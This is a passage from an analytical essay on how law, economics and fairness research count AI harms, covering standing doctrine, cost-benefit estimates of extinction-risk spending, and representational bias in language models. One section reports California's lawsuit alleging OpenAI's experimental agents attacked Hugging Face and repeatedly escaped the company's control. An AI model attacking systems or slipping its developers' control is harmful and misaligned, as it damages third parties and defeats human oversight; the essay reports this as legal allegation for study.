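Suppose the hiring system in case A turned down 50,000 people from the disadvantaged group, 10,000 of them wrongly. An auditor can establish the error rate, but nobody can tell which applicants were wrongly rejected, so each has a one-in-five chance of being a victim. A civil court that asks whether each claim is more likely than not to be true would reject all 50,000, although the errors cost the group $100 million a year.

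A court could instead order the employer to pay every applicant a fifth of the $10,000 loss, or $2,000. The employer would then pay the right total and have the right incentive to fix the system. But 40,000 people would receive money for a loss they never suffered, and the 10,000 real victims would get only a fifth of what the employer owed them. An economist who cares mainly about prevention might accept this, but it is harder to accept on the rights-based conception, which gives each victim a claim to the full amount.

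The plaintiffs in *TransUnion* also made a statistical argument. All 8,185 had asked for copies of their files, which people usually do when they are planning a purchase that will trigger a credit check. They reasoned that many of the 6,332 reports had therefore probably been sent out at some point in the 46 months that the claim covered, even if none had been in the seven months that the parties examined. The majority called this a serious argument but wanted evidence about particular people.

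Sometimes the victim is known but the wrongdoer can't be identified. In 1980 the Supreme Court of California ruled on a case brought by women whose mothers had taken DES, a drug that caused cancer in some of their daughters. The women couldn't tell which company had made the pills their mothers took, so the court let them recover damages from each manufacturer in proportion to its market share. A similar rule could help a fraud victim who can't tell which of several nearly identical AI models the fraudster used. The rule would be fair only if every developer had sold a model with the same defect, because otherwise careful developers would pay for harm caused by careless ones.

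### Injuries to a shared good

Reliable public information is a shared good, because everyone can use it and nobody owns it. If AI-generated articles and videos make it harder to tell what is true, even people who never believe a fake are worse off, because they have to check more and politicians can more easily dismiss genuine recordings as forgeries.

A reader who sued over the effect of mediocre machine-written articles on what the public believes would have trouble with every part of the standing test. The injury is not particular to her, since everyone else suffers it too. It may come from thousands of publishers, some of whom may have done nothing unlawful, and an order against one publisher would barely reduce it. A single website filled with such articles has little effect on public beliefs, so it is hard to say at which article the harm began.

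A right to receive information mainly prohibits governments from blocking it. A defender of the rights-based conception could argue that everyone has this right and that widespread fakes make it less valuable. To turn it into a claim to a trustworthy supply of information, the defender would also have to show who owes that supply and how reliable it must be.

### Injuries without a wrongdoer

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes an even harder case. It argues that people could lose control of their future without any AI rebellion or coordinated seizure of power.

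Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultural traditions need people to pass them on. If AI does these jobs better and more cheaply, these institutions depend on people less. A company that keeps its human staff loses customers to competitors that use AI. A government that raises most of its money from AI companies has less reason to please the citizens who used to pay taxes. These changes can reinforce each other, for example if companies use their growing wealth to lobby for rules that speed up automation. Kulveit and colleagues think people could eventually lose the power to reverse the process, and that this could amount to an existential catastrophe.

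The argument depends on whether institutions would keep serving people whose work they no longer need. Many states that live on oil revenue are not very accountable to their citizens, which gives the pessimists some support, though Norway is an exception. Pensioners are evidence on the other side, because democracies spend heavily on them even though they have stopped working. But pensioners live in societies that rely on human workers, soldiers and officials, so they may not be a good guide to a society that relies on none of these.

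If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the rights-based conception faces a deeper problem than the shared responsibility that worried Risse. When several companies contribute to a biased decision, an investigator may still find that one of them was careless. In gradual disempowerment, each employer may lawfully automate, each customer may buy the cheaper product, and none of them could prevent the outcome by holding back. Even with a complete record of who did what, an investigator might not find a wrongdoer. The result would be closer to Feinberg's storm than to an invasion of anyone's interests.

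### Group suits, public suits and duties to prevent

Group litigation works best where many people have small but provable losses. The 50 million people in case B have a combined loss of $250 million, which is enough to attract a lawyer. But under *TransUnion* every member of the group must have standing in order to recover damages, so combining claims doesn't help if nobody can show a concrete injury. EU law is more flexible about injunctions. Under a 2020 directive on representative actions, approved consumer organisations can ask a court to stop a company's practice by showing that it breaks the law, without proving that any consumer lost anything.

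Public authorities can go further because they sue on behalf of everyone. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, accusing it of having "endangered the public", according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns a cyberattack by OpenAI's experimental AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to the complaint, hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The attorney general also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

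Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports on a case that includes a public nuisance claim. In California, a public nuisance is one that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people, even if it affects them unequally. A private person must have suffered some special injury to sue over it, but the attorney general can sue without one. The spread of the harm is therefore part of the state's case, though it would defeat most private plaintiffs. The California Attorney General argues that people who use connected computers should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from unsafe experiments.

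The suit is a fairly easy test, though, because it involves a known attack, a single company and allegedly misleading promises about safety. Judges also disagree about how far public nuisance extends. In 2021 the Supreme Court of Oklahoma threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson because it thought the state had stretched the doctrine too far. Public enforcement also depends on officials' priorities, and Hua notes that agencies and attorneys general may have the resources to pursue only the larger cases.

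Legislators can avoid some of these problems by creating duties to prevent harm. Smuha takes environmental law as a model and recommends public monitoring, impact assessments in which citizens can take part, and a right to go to court without showing individual harm. The EU already imposes some duties of this kind. Its Digital Services Act makes the largest online platforms assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, and a platform that ignores these risks breaks the law even if no reader can prove an injury. The AI Act makes developers of the most capable general-purpose models assess and reduce "systemic" risks.

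Such a duty establishes who must act, but it doesn't necessarily give anybody a right, because a platform arguably owes its risk assessment to the public as a whole. A supporter of the rights-based conception may welcome the duty as a way to protect rights, but would find it harder to say whom the platform wrongs by breaching it.

For gradual disempowerment, the state is the most plausible duty-bearer, and climate litigation provides a precedent. In *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights held that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life by doing too little about climate change. Countless people and companies contribute to global warming, most of them legally, but the court could still hold the government to its own duty to protect people. It accepted the claim from an association of older women and rejected those of four individual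 members, who had not shown that climate change affected them severely enough.

A similar case about AI would be harder to win. The Swiss government had failed to set a national limit on future emissions, which scientists can calculate and judges can check. But there is no agreed measure of how much influence people have lost to AI, or of how much they can safely lose.

### Counting losses without naming anyone

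On the aggregate-welfare conception, there can be harm without an identified victim or wrongdoer. The hiring errors cost $100 million a year regardless of who the 10,000 victims are. A risk also counts as harm before it materialises. If each of TransUnion's 6,332 consumers had faced a 5% chance of losing $1,000, the expected loss would have been $50 each, or $316,600 in all. Damage to public information counts too. If 100 million people each spend an extra minute a day checking what they read, together they lose about 1.7 million hours a day.

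Gradual disempowerment is harder to record this way. Automation might make people richer for decades while their influence declines, so an economist who looked only at incomes would report a gain until it was too late to change course. To count the harm earlier, the economist would have to estimate how likely people are to lose control and how much worse their lives would then be.

The distributive conception doesn't require names either, because statistics about groups are enough. It matters that the hiring errors fall on people who already earned only $20,000, but not which of the 50,000 applicants they were. The decline of public information is a distributive harm if it falls mainly on people who can't afford paid news. If it affects everyone equally, comparing rich and poor won't reveal the harm.

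The same is true of disempowerment. If the owners of AI companies kept their influence while everyone else lost theirs, power would be distributed far more unequally. If the owners lost their influence too, people would be more equal than before. Someone who cared only about the gaps between people would not object to that, but someone who thinks everyone should have enough control over their own life would.

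## How do economists put a figure on AI catastrophe?

Governments use cost-benefit analysis to decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. An analyst lists what the measure would change and puts a money value on each change. Future effects count for less, usually by a few per cent for each year of delay. The measure passes if its total benefits exceed its total costs. A catastrophe can be included only once someone has put a money value on human lives.

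### The value of a statistical life

Suppose 1,000 people each face a one-in-a-thousand risk of death, and each would pay $10,000 to avoid it. On average, one of them would die. Together they would pay $10 million (1,000 × $10,000) to prevent that one death, and this total is the value of a statistical life (VSL). Dividing each person's payment by the risk gives the same figure ($10,000 ÷ 0.001 = $10 million). Each person has put a price only on a small change in risk, so the VSL isn't an amount for which anyone would agree to die.

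Economists have two ways to find out what people would pay to reduce their risk of dying, as Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They can ask people directly or study behaviour, such as how much people spend on smoke alarms and how much extra pay they accept for dangerous work. US agencies rely mainly on wage data and European ones on surveys. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for the value of a statistical life in 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

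The same arithmetic produces very large numbers for AI. At a VSL of $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than the United States produces per person in a year, which is about $85,000 of gross domestic product (GDP).

### Choosing between consumption and safety

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, built a model on this arithmetic. A typical person divides an income, *y*, between consumption, *c*, and work to make AI safer, *x*. At the end of the period there is a probability, *δ*(*x*), that everyone dies, and it falls as *x* rises. The person chooses *x* to get the highest expected wellbeing:

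*u*(*c*) + [1 − *δ*(*x*)] × *V*, where *c* + *x* = *y*

Here *u*(*c*) is the wellbeing that comes from consumption now, and *V* is the discounted wellbeing from the rest of the person's life.

An extra dollar of safety spending costs *u*′(*c*), the wellbeing that the dollar would have bought as consumption. In return the person gets −*δ*′(*x*) × *V*, which is the fall in the risk multiplied by what the person stands to lose. The best amount of spending is where the two are equal:

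*u*′(*c*) = −*δ*′(*x*) × *V*

Economists call this the first-order condition. Multiplying both sides by *x* and dividing them by *c* × *u*′(*c*) gives a more useful version:

*x* ÷ *c* = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%, and Jones thinks it is at least 0.01. The calculation uses a risk of 1% over the next two decades. The value of life is the value of a statistical life, $10 million, divided by average annual consumption of about $56,000, which gives about 180 years of consumption. Multiplying the three numbers gives 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%, which suggests spending a little under 2% of GDP on safety.

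For a more exact answer, Jones has to specify how spending affects the risk. The baseline assumes a 1% risk of extinction in ten years' time and gives no weight to future generations. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the optimal amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This is much higher than 1.8% because the effectiveness of spending is 0.275 in the full model instead of 0.01.

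| Change to the baseline | Recommended spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3 |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2 |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9 |
| The VSL is $5 million | 8.3 |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2 |
| One future generation, as large as today's population, also counts | 29.5 |

Nobody knows the right inputs, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn inputs, including a risk between 0% and 2%. Recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in about 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. In the model, this happens if the baseline risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, or if spending is only a fifth as effective.

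Jones's published chapter also concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios, though it refers to risks over the "next decade or two", while the working paper referred to the next decade. For the United States, 1% of GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson's (2026) interview with Jones.

The working paper's baseline result is hard to reconcile with its own VSL. Giving up 15.8% of $56,000 every year for ten years costs a person about $88,000, but it lowers the risk by only a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. Jones appears to count ten years of spending when calculating the fall in risk, but only one year of lost consumption when calculating the cost. If both calculations used ten years, the first dollar would buy about 40 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend in the baseline would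 be zero. Heavy spending could still make sense if the risk were higher. At a risk of 5%, the median answer to one question in a large survey of AI researchers, the first dollar would buy about $2 worth of safety.

### Living people's interests

Shulman and Thornley argue for spending without relying on this model. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10% risk of catastrophe from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from nuclear war. Together these come to at least 17% over the century, or 1.85% a decade. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, so an American has roughly a 1% risk of dying in one within ten years.

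They then propose a package of measures including better vaccines and protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new diseases, nuclear arms control and AI safety research. It would cost less than $400 billion over the decade. They assume it would lower the probability of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, saving 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the bottom of the official range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting that sum by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, so the benefits exceed the cost even on cautious assumptions.

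About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already alive. The argument therefore works even for someone who gives no weight to future people. Shulman and Thornley consider this a political advantage, because a government that gave overwhelming weight to future people might demand sacrifices that voters would reject.

AI safety and governance would receive at most $10 billion of the $400 billion, and most of the rest would go to preventing pandemics, so the $646 billion is not an estimate of what AI safety work is worth.

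### How much risk could faster growth justify?

AI might also make people much richer, and economists have to weigh that gain against the danger. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023; journal version 2024) uses a separate model to compare a world where consumption grows by 2% a year with one where AI raises growth to 10% but might kill everyone at the outset. It calculates the largest one-off risk of extinction that would be worth taking.

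The figure depends mostly on how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. Economists measure this with a number, *γ*. If *γ* is 1, doubling a person's consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing however rich they are. If *γ* is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

| *γ* | 10% growth | 10% growth, and death rates halve | Unlimited consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
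| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

In the middle row, where *γ* is 2, Jones's figures put wellbeing at 6 units a year today, and no amount of money can raise it above 7. If wellbeing would otherwise stay at 6 forever, a risk of up to one in seven, about 14%, would be worth taking to reach 7. But ordinary growth would deliver about half of that gain anyway, after discounting, so the limit is half as high, at 7.1%.

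Longer lives don't lose value in this way. If AI halved death rates, life expectancy would double from 100 to 200 years, and people could rationally accept a risk of more than 25% even with *γ* at 3. This result assumes a very large medical advance, so it only weakly supports taking such a risk now.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, make a similar comparison for a planner who wants the best for humanity. If AI raised growth to 30% a year and the discount rate were 3%, the planner would accept up to a 45% risk of immediate extinction with *γ* at 1, but only 0.28% with *γ* at 1.5 and about 0.001% with *γ* at 2. (Their text gives the second figure as 0.0028%, but their table gives a probability of 0.0028, which is 0.28%.) They think values of *γ* above 1 are realistic and conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety.

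With *γ* at 2 and growth at 10%, Jones would accept a risk more than 5,000 times as large as Growiec and Prettner would. The main reason is that they differ on the level of consumption at which life is no better than death. Jones's model sets it at a seventh of the US average, or less than $6,000 a year. Growiec and Prettner's results imply a level tens of thousands of times below today's consumption, so people are already close to maximum welfare and growth can add almost nothing.

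Neither assumption is convincing. Many people live on less than $6,000 a year and value their lives. And if Growiec and Prettner's figures were right, someone who lost 99% of their consumption would keep more than 99% of their wellbeing. The tolerable risk therefore depends heavily on an assumption about extreme poverty that has little to do with AI.

### From small risks to extinction

Economists usually calculate the VSL from changes in risk of about 1 in 10,000. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid such a risk would have to pay $1 million to avoid a risk of 1 in 10 at the same rate, and most people don't have that much. The VSL therefore becomes less reliable as the risk grows. This is a bigger problem for Jones's calculations, which start from a 1% risk, than for Shulman and Thornley's package, which would change each American's risk by about 1 in 1,800.

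A harder problem is that the VSL is based on deaths that leave the rest of society intact. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, points out that Jones has to treat the loss of everyone as the sum of individual losses. To test whether governments act as if this were true, Chevalier looks at US spending on asteroid defence. On a generous estimate, the US spends $3 billion to cut the risk to Americans by about 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years. That implies a value of roughly $750,000 per American life, a tenth of the $7.5 million implied by Jones's model.

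This doesn't show that Americans care less about extinction than about car crashes. In a 2023 survey, only 9% thought NASA should do no work on asteroid defence. Chevalier suggests that people may find very small probabilities hard to judge, and that countries may leave the spending to others because deflecting an asteroid protects everyone. Spending on AI safety also protects countries that don't pay for it, and a rival that keeps building risky systems could undo the benefit.

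The VSL could also be too low for this purpose. Each person faces the same risk of death whether 10% of the population is certain to die or there is a 10% chance of extinction, so the model treats the two as equally bad. Jones acknowledges that many people would think extinction worse. They may be thinking of future generations, or of the loss of everything people have built.

### Uncertain probabilities and fat tails

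Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. The economist Danial Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, warns that the wording of questions and the difficulty of judging small probabilities can distort such answers. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) questions an assumption behind the estimates. Jones assumes that a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals would harm people, without examining whether it would have reasons to help them.

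Shulman and Thornley reply that the estimates don't have to be accurate, as long as the risk is above some low level. That is a good argument for cheap measures but a weaker one for spending several per cent of GDP, since Jones's recommendation drops from 15.8% to zero when the risk falls from 1% to 0.1%. Uncertainty can also be a reason to spend more. Lashkari mentions ambiguity aversion, which means preparing for the worst probability in the plausible range when there is no good reason to trust any single estimate.

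In 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman raised a deeper problem in work on climate change. The least likely outcomes can determine the expected loss if the probability distribution has a fat tail, meaning that extreme outcomes become less likely only slowly as they get worse. Suppose a $1 billion disaster has a probability of 1 in 100, and a disaster ten times larger is always only five times less likely. The $1 billion disaster then adds $10 million to the expected loss, a $10 billion disaster adds $20 million, and a $100 billion disaster adds $40 million. The total keeps growing for as long as the analyst adds larger disasters.

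A common reply is that the damage must have an upper limit. In the invented country of the four cases, the worst outcome is the death of 100 million people, which at $10 million per death is a loss of $1,000 trillion. Multiplying that by any probability gives a finite number. Weitzman accepted that a limit would make the sum finite, but thought the result would then depend heavily on where the analyst set the limit. An economist who also counted future people would set the limit far higher.

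### What does safety spending buy?

The weakest number in all these calculations is how much the spending would reduce the risk. In Jones's baseline, $400 billion would lower it by less than 0.005 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley assume that the same amount would lower it by 0.1 percentage points, more than 20 times as much. Their package includes defences against pandemics, which people understand better than AI, and this may explain part of the gap. But neither figure comes from measurement. Shulman and Thornley support theirs by asking readers to imagine 1,000 possible versions of our world and consider whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them.

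Spending could also do harm. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that people in the field often accuse each other of increasing the risk, and worries about what $100 billion a year would do. Lashkari doubts that one can separate safety spending from AI development at all, because most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how AI develops. If a safety rule delays a useful medicine, the delay is one of the rule's harms.

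An analyst who can't estimate how much AI safety work reduces risk can instead calculate how large the reduction would have to be to justify the spending. On Shulman and Thornley's most cautious figures, $10 billion of work would pay for itself if it lowered the probability of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. A sceptic would then have to argue that the work achieves less than that. A trillion-dollar programme would have to lower the probability by about 1 in 650, and its supporters would need much better evidence.

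### Ranking the four cases in dollars

Applied to the four cases, with a VSL of $10 million, cost-benefit analysis gives this ranking:

| Case | Calculation | Result | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| D. Extinction risk | 100 million people × 1/1,000 × $10 million | Expected loss of $1 trillion | 1 |
| B. Privacy loss | 50 million people × $5 | Loss of $250 million | 2 |
| A. Discrimination | 10,000 people × $10,000 | Loss of $100 million a year | 3 |
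| C. Job loss | (100 million × $60) − (200,000 × $20,000) | Net gain of $2 billion a year | Not a harm |

The human-rights criteria also rank extinction first, but they rank discrimination above privacy loss. Privacy loss ranks higher in dollars because there are 50 million losses of $5, and because a dollar counts the same whoever loses it, even though the rejected applicants are the poorest people in the four cases. That order can change over time, because the $5 is a single payment while the applicants lose $10,000 every year. If nobody corrects the system, discrimination overtakes privacy loss in the third year.

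Case D's place at the top of the ranking is much more secure. Its probability would have to fall from 1 in 1,000 to below 1 in 4 million before its expected loss fell below case B's $250 million. A poorer country would have a lower VSL, because people there can afford to pay less for safety, but even a VSL of $100,000 would give case D an expected loss of $10 billion.

Case C leaves the list because it passes the Kaldor-Hicks test, which the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. A change passes if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers in full and still be better off. The displaced workers together lose $4 billion a year. Each of the 100 million winners could pay them $40 of their $60 gain, which would cover the whole loss, and keep $20. The test doesn't require the winners to pay anything, so the automation passes even if the workers receive nothing.

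Kaldor and Hicks wanted a less strict standard than the Pareto test, which counts a change as an improvement only if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Few large policies can pass the Pareto test, since even a useful new railway may ruin a ferry company. Kaldor thought economists could establish whether the total had grown and leave politicians to decide about compensation. Defenders of the Kaldor-Hicks test add that people who lose from one change will probably gain from others. That is plausible if the losses fall on different people each time, but not if the same workers lose their jobs in one wave of automation after another.

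A large enough gain would remove case D from the list too. Each person's share of the expected loss is $10,000, so an AI that created the danger but also made everyone $11,000 better off would pass the test. But compensation makes less sense here, because a catastrophe would leave nobody to pay or receive it.

A government also can't use the $1 trillion alone to decide how much to spend on preventing extinction, because that depends on how far the money would reduce the risk. Cutting the risk in case D by a tenth would be worth $100 billion. A programme that achieved this would pass a cost-benefit test if it cost $50 billion but fail if it cost $150 billion.

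## What do fairness researchers count as harm?

A cost-benefit analyst records the discrimination in case A as $100 million of lost income a year. Fairness researchers count that loss too, but they also consider which group bears it and whether the system portrays the group's members as inferior. In 2017 Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach named the two kinds of harm allocative and representational. An allocative harm occurs when a system unfairly deprives people in a social group of a resource or opportunity, such as a loan or a job. A representational harm occurs when a system's output lowers a group's standing by affecting what people believe about it. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a search engine that returned pornographic websites for "Black girls" but not for "white girls".

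Crawford compared the two in a keynote speech the same year, and the online guide *bias i* reproduces the comparison. Allocative harms, such as a refused loan, are immediate and easy to quantify, while representational harms, such as people coming to picture every engineer as a man, are long-term, diffuse and hard to formalise. This difference may explain why researchers had concentrated on allocation.

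In *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, Engelmann and Susser (2026) add that most high-stakes systems used to predict things like whether a borrower would default or an employee would do well, so the obvious worry was who got the loan or the job. Chatbots and image generators mainly produce descriptions, which makes how people are represented a more pressing concern.

Allocative harm is arguably the neglected kind of harm in language research. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, cite a review of 30 papers that gave allocative harm as a motive for their work. Only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it, and those four studied software that guesses people's occupations, which is quite different from deciding whom to hire.

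### Four kinds of representational harm

Stereotyping applies an oversimplified belief to a group and so reinforces the group's place in a social hierarchy. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) reports a test of three language models on 15 pairs of sentences with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in standard American English. The models tended to infer from the African American English versions that the writer had little formal education or was working class. They were more cautious with the standard versions, and sometimes answered that the text was too short to tell.

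*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) counts flattering stereotypes as representational harms. One example is the belief that all members of an ethnic minority are naturally hard-working.

Demeaning a group means casting it as lower in status or less worthy of respect. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), models rated tweets in African American English as less articulate than standard English tweets with the same meaning. The gap was 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations, depending on the model. If the ratings follow a bell curve, roughly three-quarters of the standard English tweets would score above the average tweet in African American English. Some gaps grew when the models rated both versions side by side.

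Erasure is the failure to recognise that a group exists or differs from others. *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (2026) cites earlier research showing that when users ask for a story without specifying the characters, language models often leave minority groups out or give them subordinate roles. Any one of these stories may be unobjectionable, since few stories can include everyone.

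The fourth kind is denying people the chance to identify themselves. *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (Wang, Barocas and colleagues, 2022) defines this as imposing an identity on people without their consent. *When the Top Answer Decides* (2026) describes models that assign a gender to a writer whose text contains no clue to it. Two of the models tended to answer that the writer was a girl, and another answered "non-binary". Researchers disagree about whether denying self-identification belongs on the list. Katzman and colleagues think it can lead to representational harm but isn't one itself, while Corvi and colleagues treat it as a consequence of sorting individuals into groups.

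### Where the harm happens

Researchers also disagree about whether the harm lies in the output, in people's minds or in what people do next. Corvi and colleagues separate what a system does with words from the effects of those words. In their account, stereotyping, demeaning and erasure are things a system does, and the harm is their effect, which is to further entrench a harmful hierarchy. They think this effect occurs as soon as the system produces the output.

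Chien and Danks (2024), in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, locate the harm in people's thoughts and feelings. They found that nearly all existing definitions relied on observable behaviour, such as discrimination or violence, which they regard as only a symptom. In their example, a lender's algorithm labels an applicant a credit risk but still approves the loan. The applicant has lost no money, but may wrongly start to think less of themselves. Psychologists already have questionnaires for some of these effects, including social anxiety and regret over decisions. But few users would fill one in after every conversation with a chatbot, so Chien and Danks accept that researchers will often have to infer the harm from behaviour.

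The two accounts disagree about a demeaning story that a user deletes unread. Under Corvi and colleagues' definition, the story seems to count as harmful, because the system has already reproduced the hierarchy. Chien and Danks's account implies that it harms nobody, because no one's beliefs or feelings have changed. Chien and Danks's view is more plausible here, and it also fits the ordinary definition of harm better, since nobody would have been better off if the system had never written the story.

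### Measuring representational harm

Some harms, such as slurs, are visible in a single output, but others appear only as a pattern across many. A bedtime story about a brave boy is harmless, but a model that makes boys brave and girls kind in thousands of stories is stereotyping. *Once Upon a Bias* (2026) looks for such patterns in 67,200 children's stories from 16 models, using matched requests that differ only in whether the story is for a daughter or a son. Corvi and colleagues' method classifies individual outputs, so it could miss these patterns.

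Katzman and colleagues found five ways of measuring unfairness in image tagging and four types of representational harm, with no one-to-one match between them. A developer who runs one test therefore can't conclude that a system is free of representational harm. Someone also has to decide which associations are harmful. *StereoTales* (2026) left that judgement to people outside the research team, because the team's own labels would have built its cultural assumptions into the results.

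Accuracy is a poor substitute for that judgement. Engelmann and Susser discuss a study of image searches that returned mostly men for "doctor" and mostly women for "nurse". The results roughly matched the American workforce, but they may also have helped keep it that way. An inaccurate output may be harmless or even useful. In *The Personality Trap* (2026), GPT-4o made about 29% of its invented people non-binary, far more than in any real population, but this hardly erases non-binary people. Engelmann and Susser would judge both cases by whether they help or hinder people in taking part in society as equals, a standard they borrow from the philosopher Nancy Fraser. They think the public has to argue about this, because no metric can settle it.

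### Does biased output predict biased decisions?

If biased scores and descriptions reliably led to biased decisions, developers could test only the output and not the decisions based on it. Cyberey and colleagues tested part of this assumption with ten language models. In the main task, the models scored how well applicants suited four real job listings. The résumés carried names associated with men or women from four ethnic groups. The researchers then simulated an employer who picks the highest-scoring applicants, and checked whether common measures of bias in the scores predicted which groups got picked.

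One common measure, the gap between two groups' average scores, barely predicted the gap in their selection rates. The correlation was 0.13, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Another measure, rank-biserial correlation, reached 0.86. It compares every applicant in one group with every applicant in the other and records how often each group's applicant scores higher.

An invented example shows how averages can mislead. Ten people from each of two groups apply for nine interviews. In the first group, nine people score 80 and one scores 10, while everyone in the second group scores 73. Both groups average 73, so the usual measure shows no bias, yet the first group gets all nine interviews. The first group wins 90 of the 100 pairwise comparisons and loses 10, so the rank-biserial correlation is 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8.

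The average gap predicted selection much better in a second task, grading essays, where the correlation was 0.89. Cyberey and colleagues think this is because the essay scores were more evenly spread, while the résumé scores had more extreme values. One would also expect a measure based on rankings to predict a selection based on rankings. The experiment shows that a fair average doesn't guarantee a fair choice, but it compares decisions with scores, not with stereotypes in free text.

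There is less evidence on free text. In the study with 15 sentence pairs, Claude Haiku and Llama 3.2 were the most likely to infer a lack of education from African American English. Llama 3.2 and Phi-4 less often agreed to trust speakers of the dialect. Only Llama 3.2 showed both patterns, which is too little evidence to establish a link between stereotyping and distrust. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) reviews earlier work on the associations inside models and concludes that they were of little use for predicting bias in practical tasks.

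Models can show bias against a group in their text but favour it in their decisions. They rate African American English as inarticulate, but *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) finds that they favour Black and female job candidates and penalise disabled ones. The effects were small in models trained only on ordinary text and much larger after further training to follow instructions and human preferences. Perhaps that training teaches models to compensate when an applicant's race is obvious but not when it can only be inferred from dialect.

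That pattern may not hold everywhere. *FairFund-Bench* (2026) describes two earlier studies that tested overlapping sets of models. One found discrimination in favour of women and ethnic minorities, while the other found discrimination against them. Differences in how researchers design their tests may explain the conflict.

Statistical errors can also create apparent bias. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) gave four models profiles that were identical except for names suggesting six combinations of race and gender, and collected 7,909 decisions on hiring, lending and medical triage. In an early draft, they compared the spread across the six groups with the difference between two repeated runs. The ratio was about 2.4, which they took for substantial bias. But the gap between the highest and lowest of six random numbers is on average 2.25 times the gap between two,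 so nearly all of that ratio was noise. After they corrected for this, a small effect remained in some hiring tests, where names associated with white men scored lowest.

A model may also have a bias that doesn't show in its text or decisions. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) measured how competent several models internally represented a user to be. The user's race, gender and social class affected this representation even when the models' answers showed no gap between groups. Altering the representation directly changed the models' behaviour, including in a hiring task. A developer who tests only the answers could therefore miss a bias that emerges later.

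### A harm in itself?

Many researchers treat representational harm mainly as a cause of allocative harm. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) calls allocational bias "a direct consequence of representational bias". For example, an employer who has absorbed a stereotype may reject good candidates. In *Fairness in representation*, Abbasi, Friedler and colleagues (2019) showed mathematically how stereotyping in a system's data can lead to unfair allocations later. But the mixed evidence from language models suggests that representational harm does not reliably lead to allocative harm. If representational harm mattered only because it led to allocative harm, a model that demeaned people but made fair decisions would be nearly harmless.

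Other researchers think it would still do harm. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) argues that spreading a racial stereotype is a representational harm even if no lender ever acts on it. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, 2022) calls such harms "damaging in their own right", though it accepts that they often lead to allocative ones. Fraser's example of a Black Wall Street banker who can't get a taxi supports this view, because his problem is how people see him, which a higher salary wouldn't fix.

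A sceptic could reply that being offended is not the same as being harmed. In *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs*, Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024) revive Feinberg's point that an unpleasant experience is harmful only if it sets back an interest. They also describe a case in which a company's algorithm rejects a job seeker because of a protected characteristic, but the job seeker never wanted that job and happily takes another. The company has wronged the job seeker but has not necessarily harmed them.

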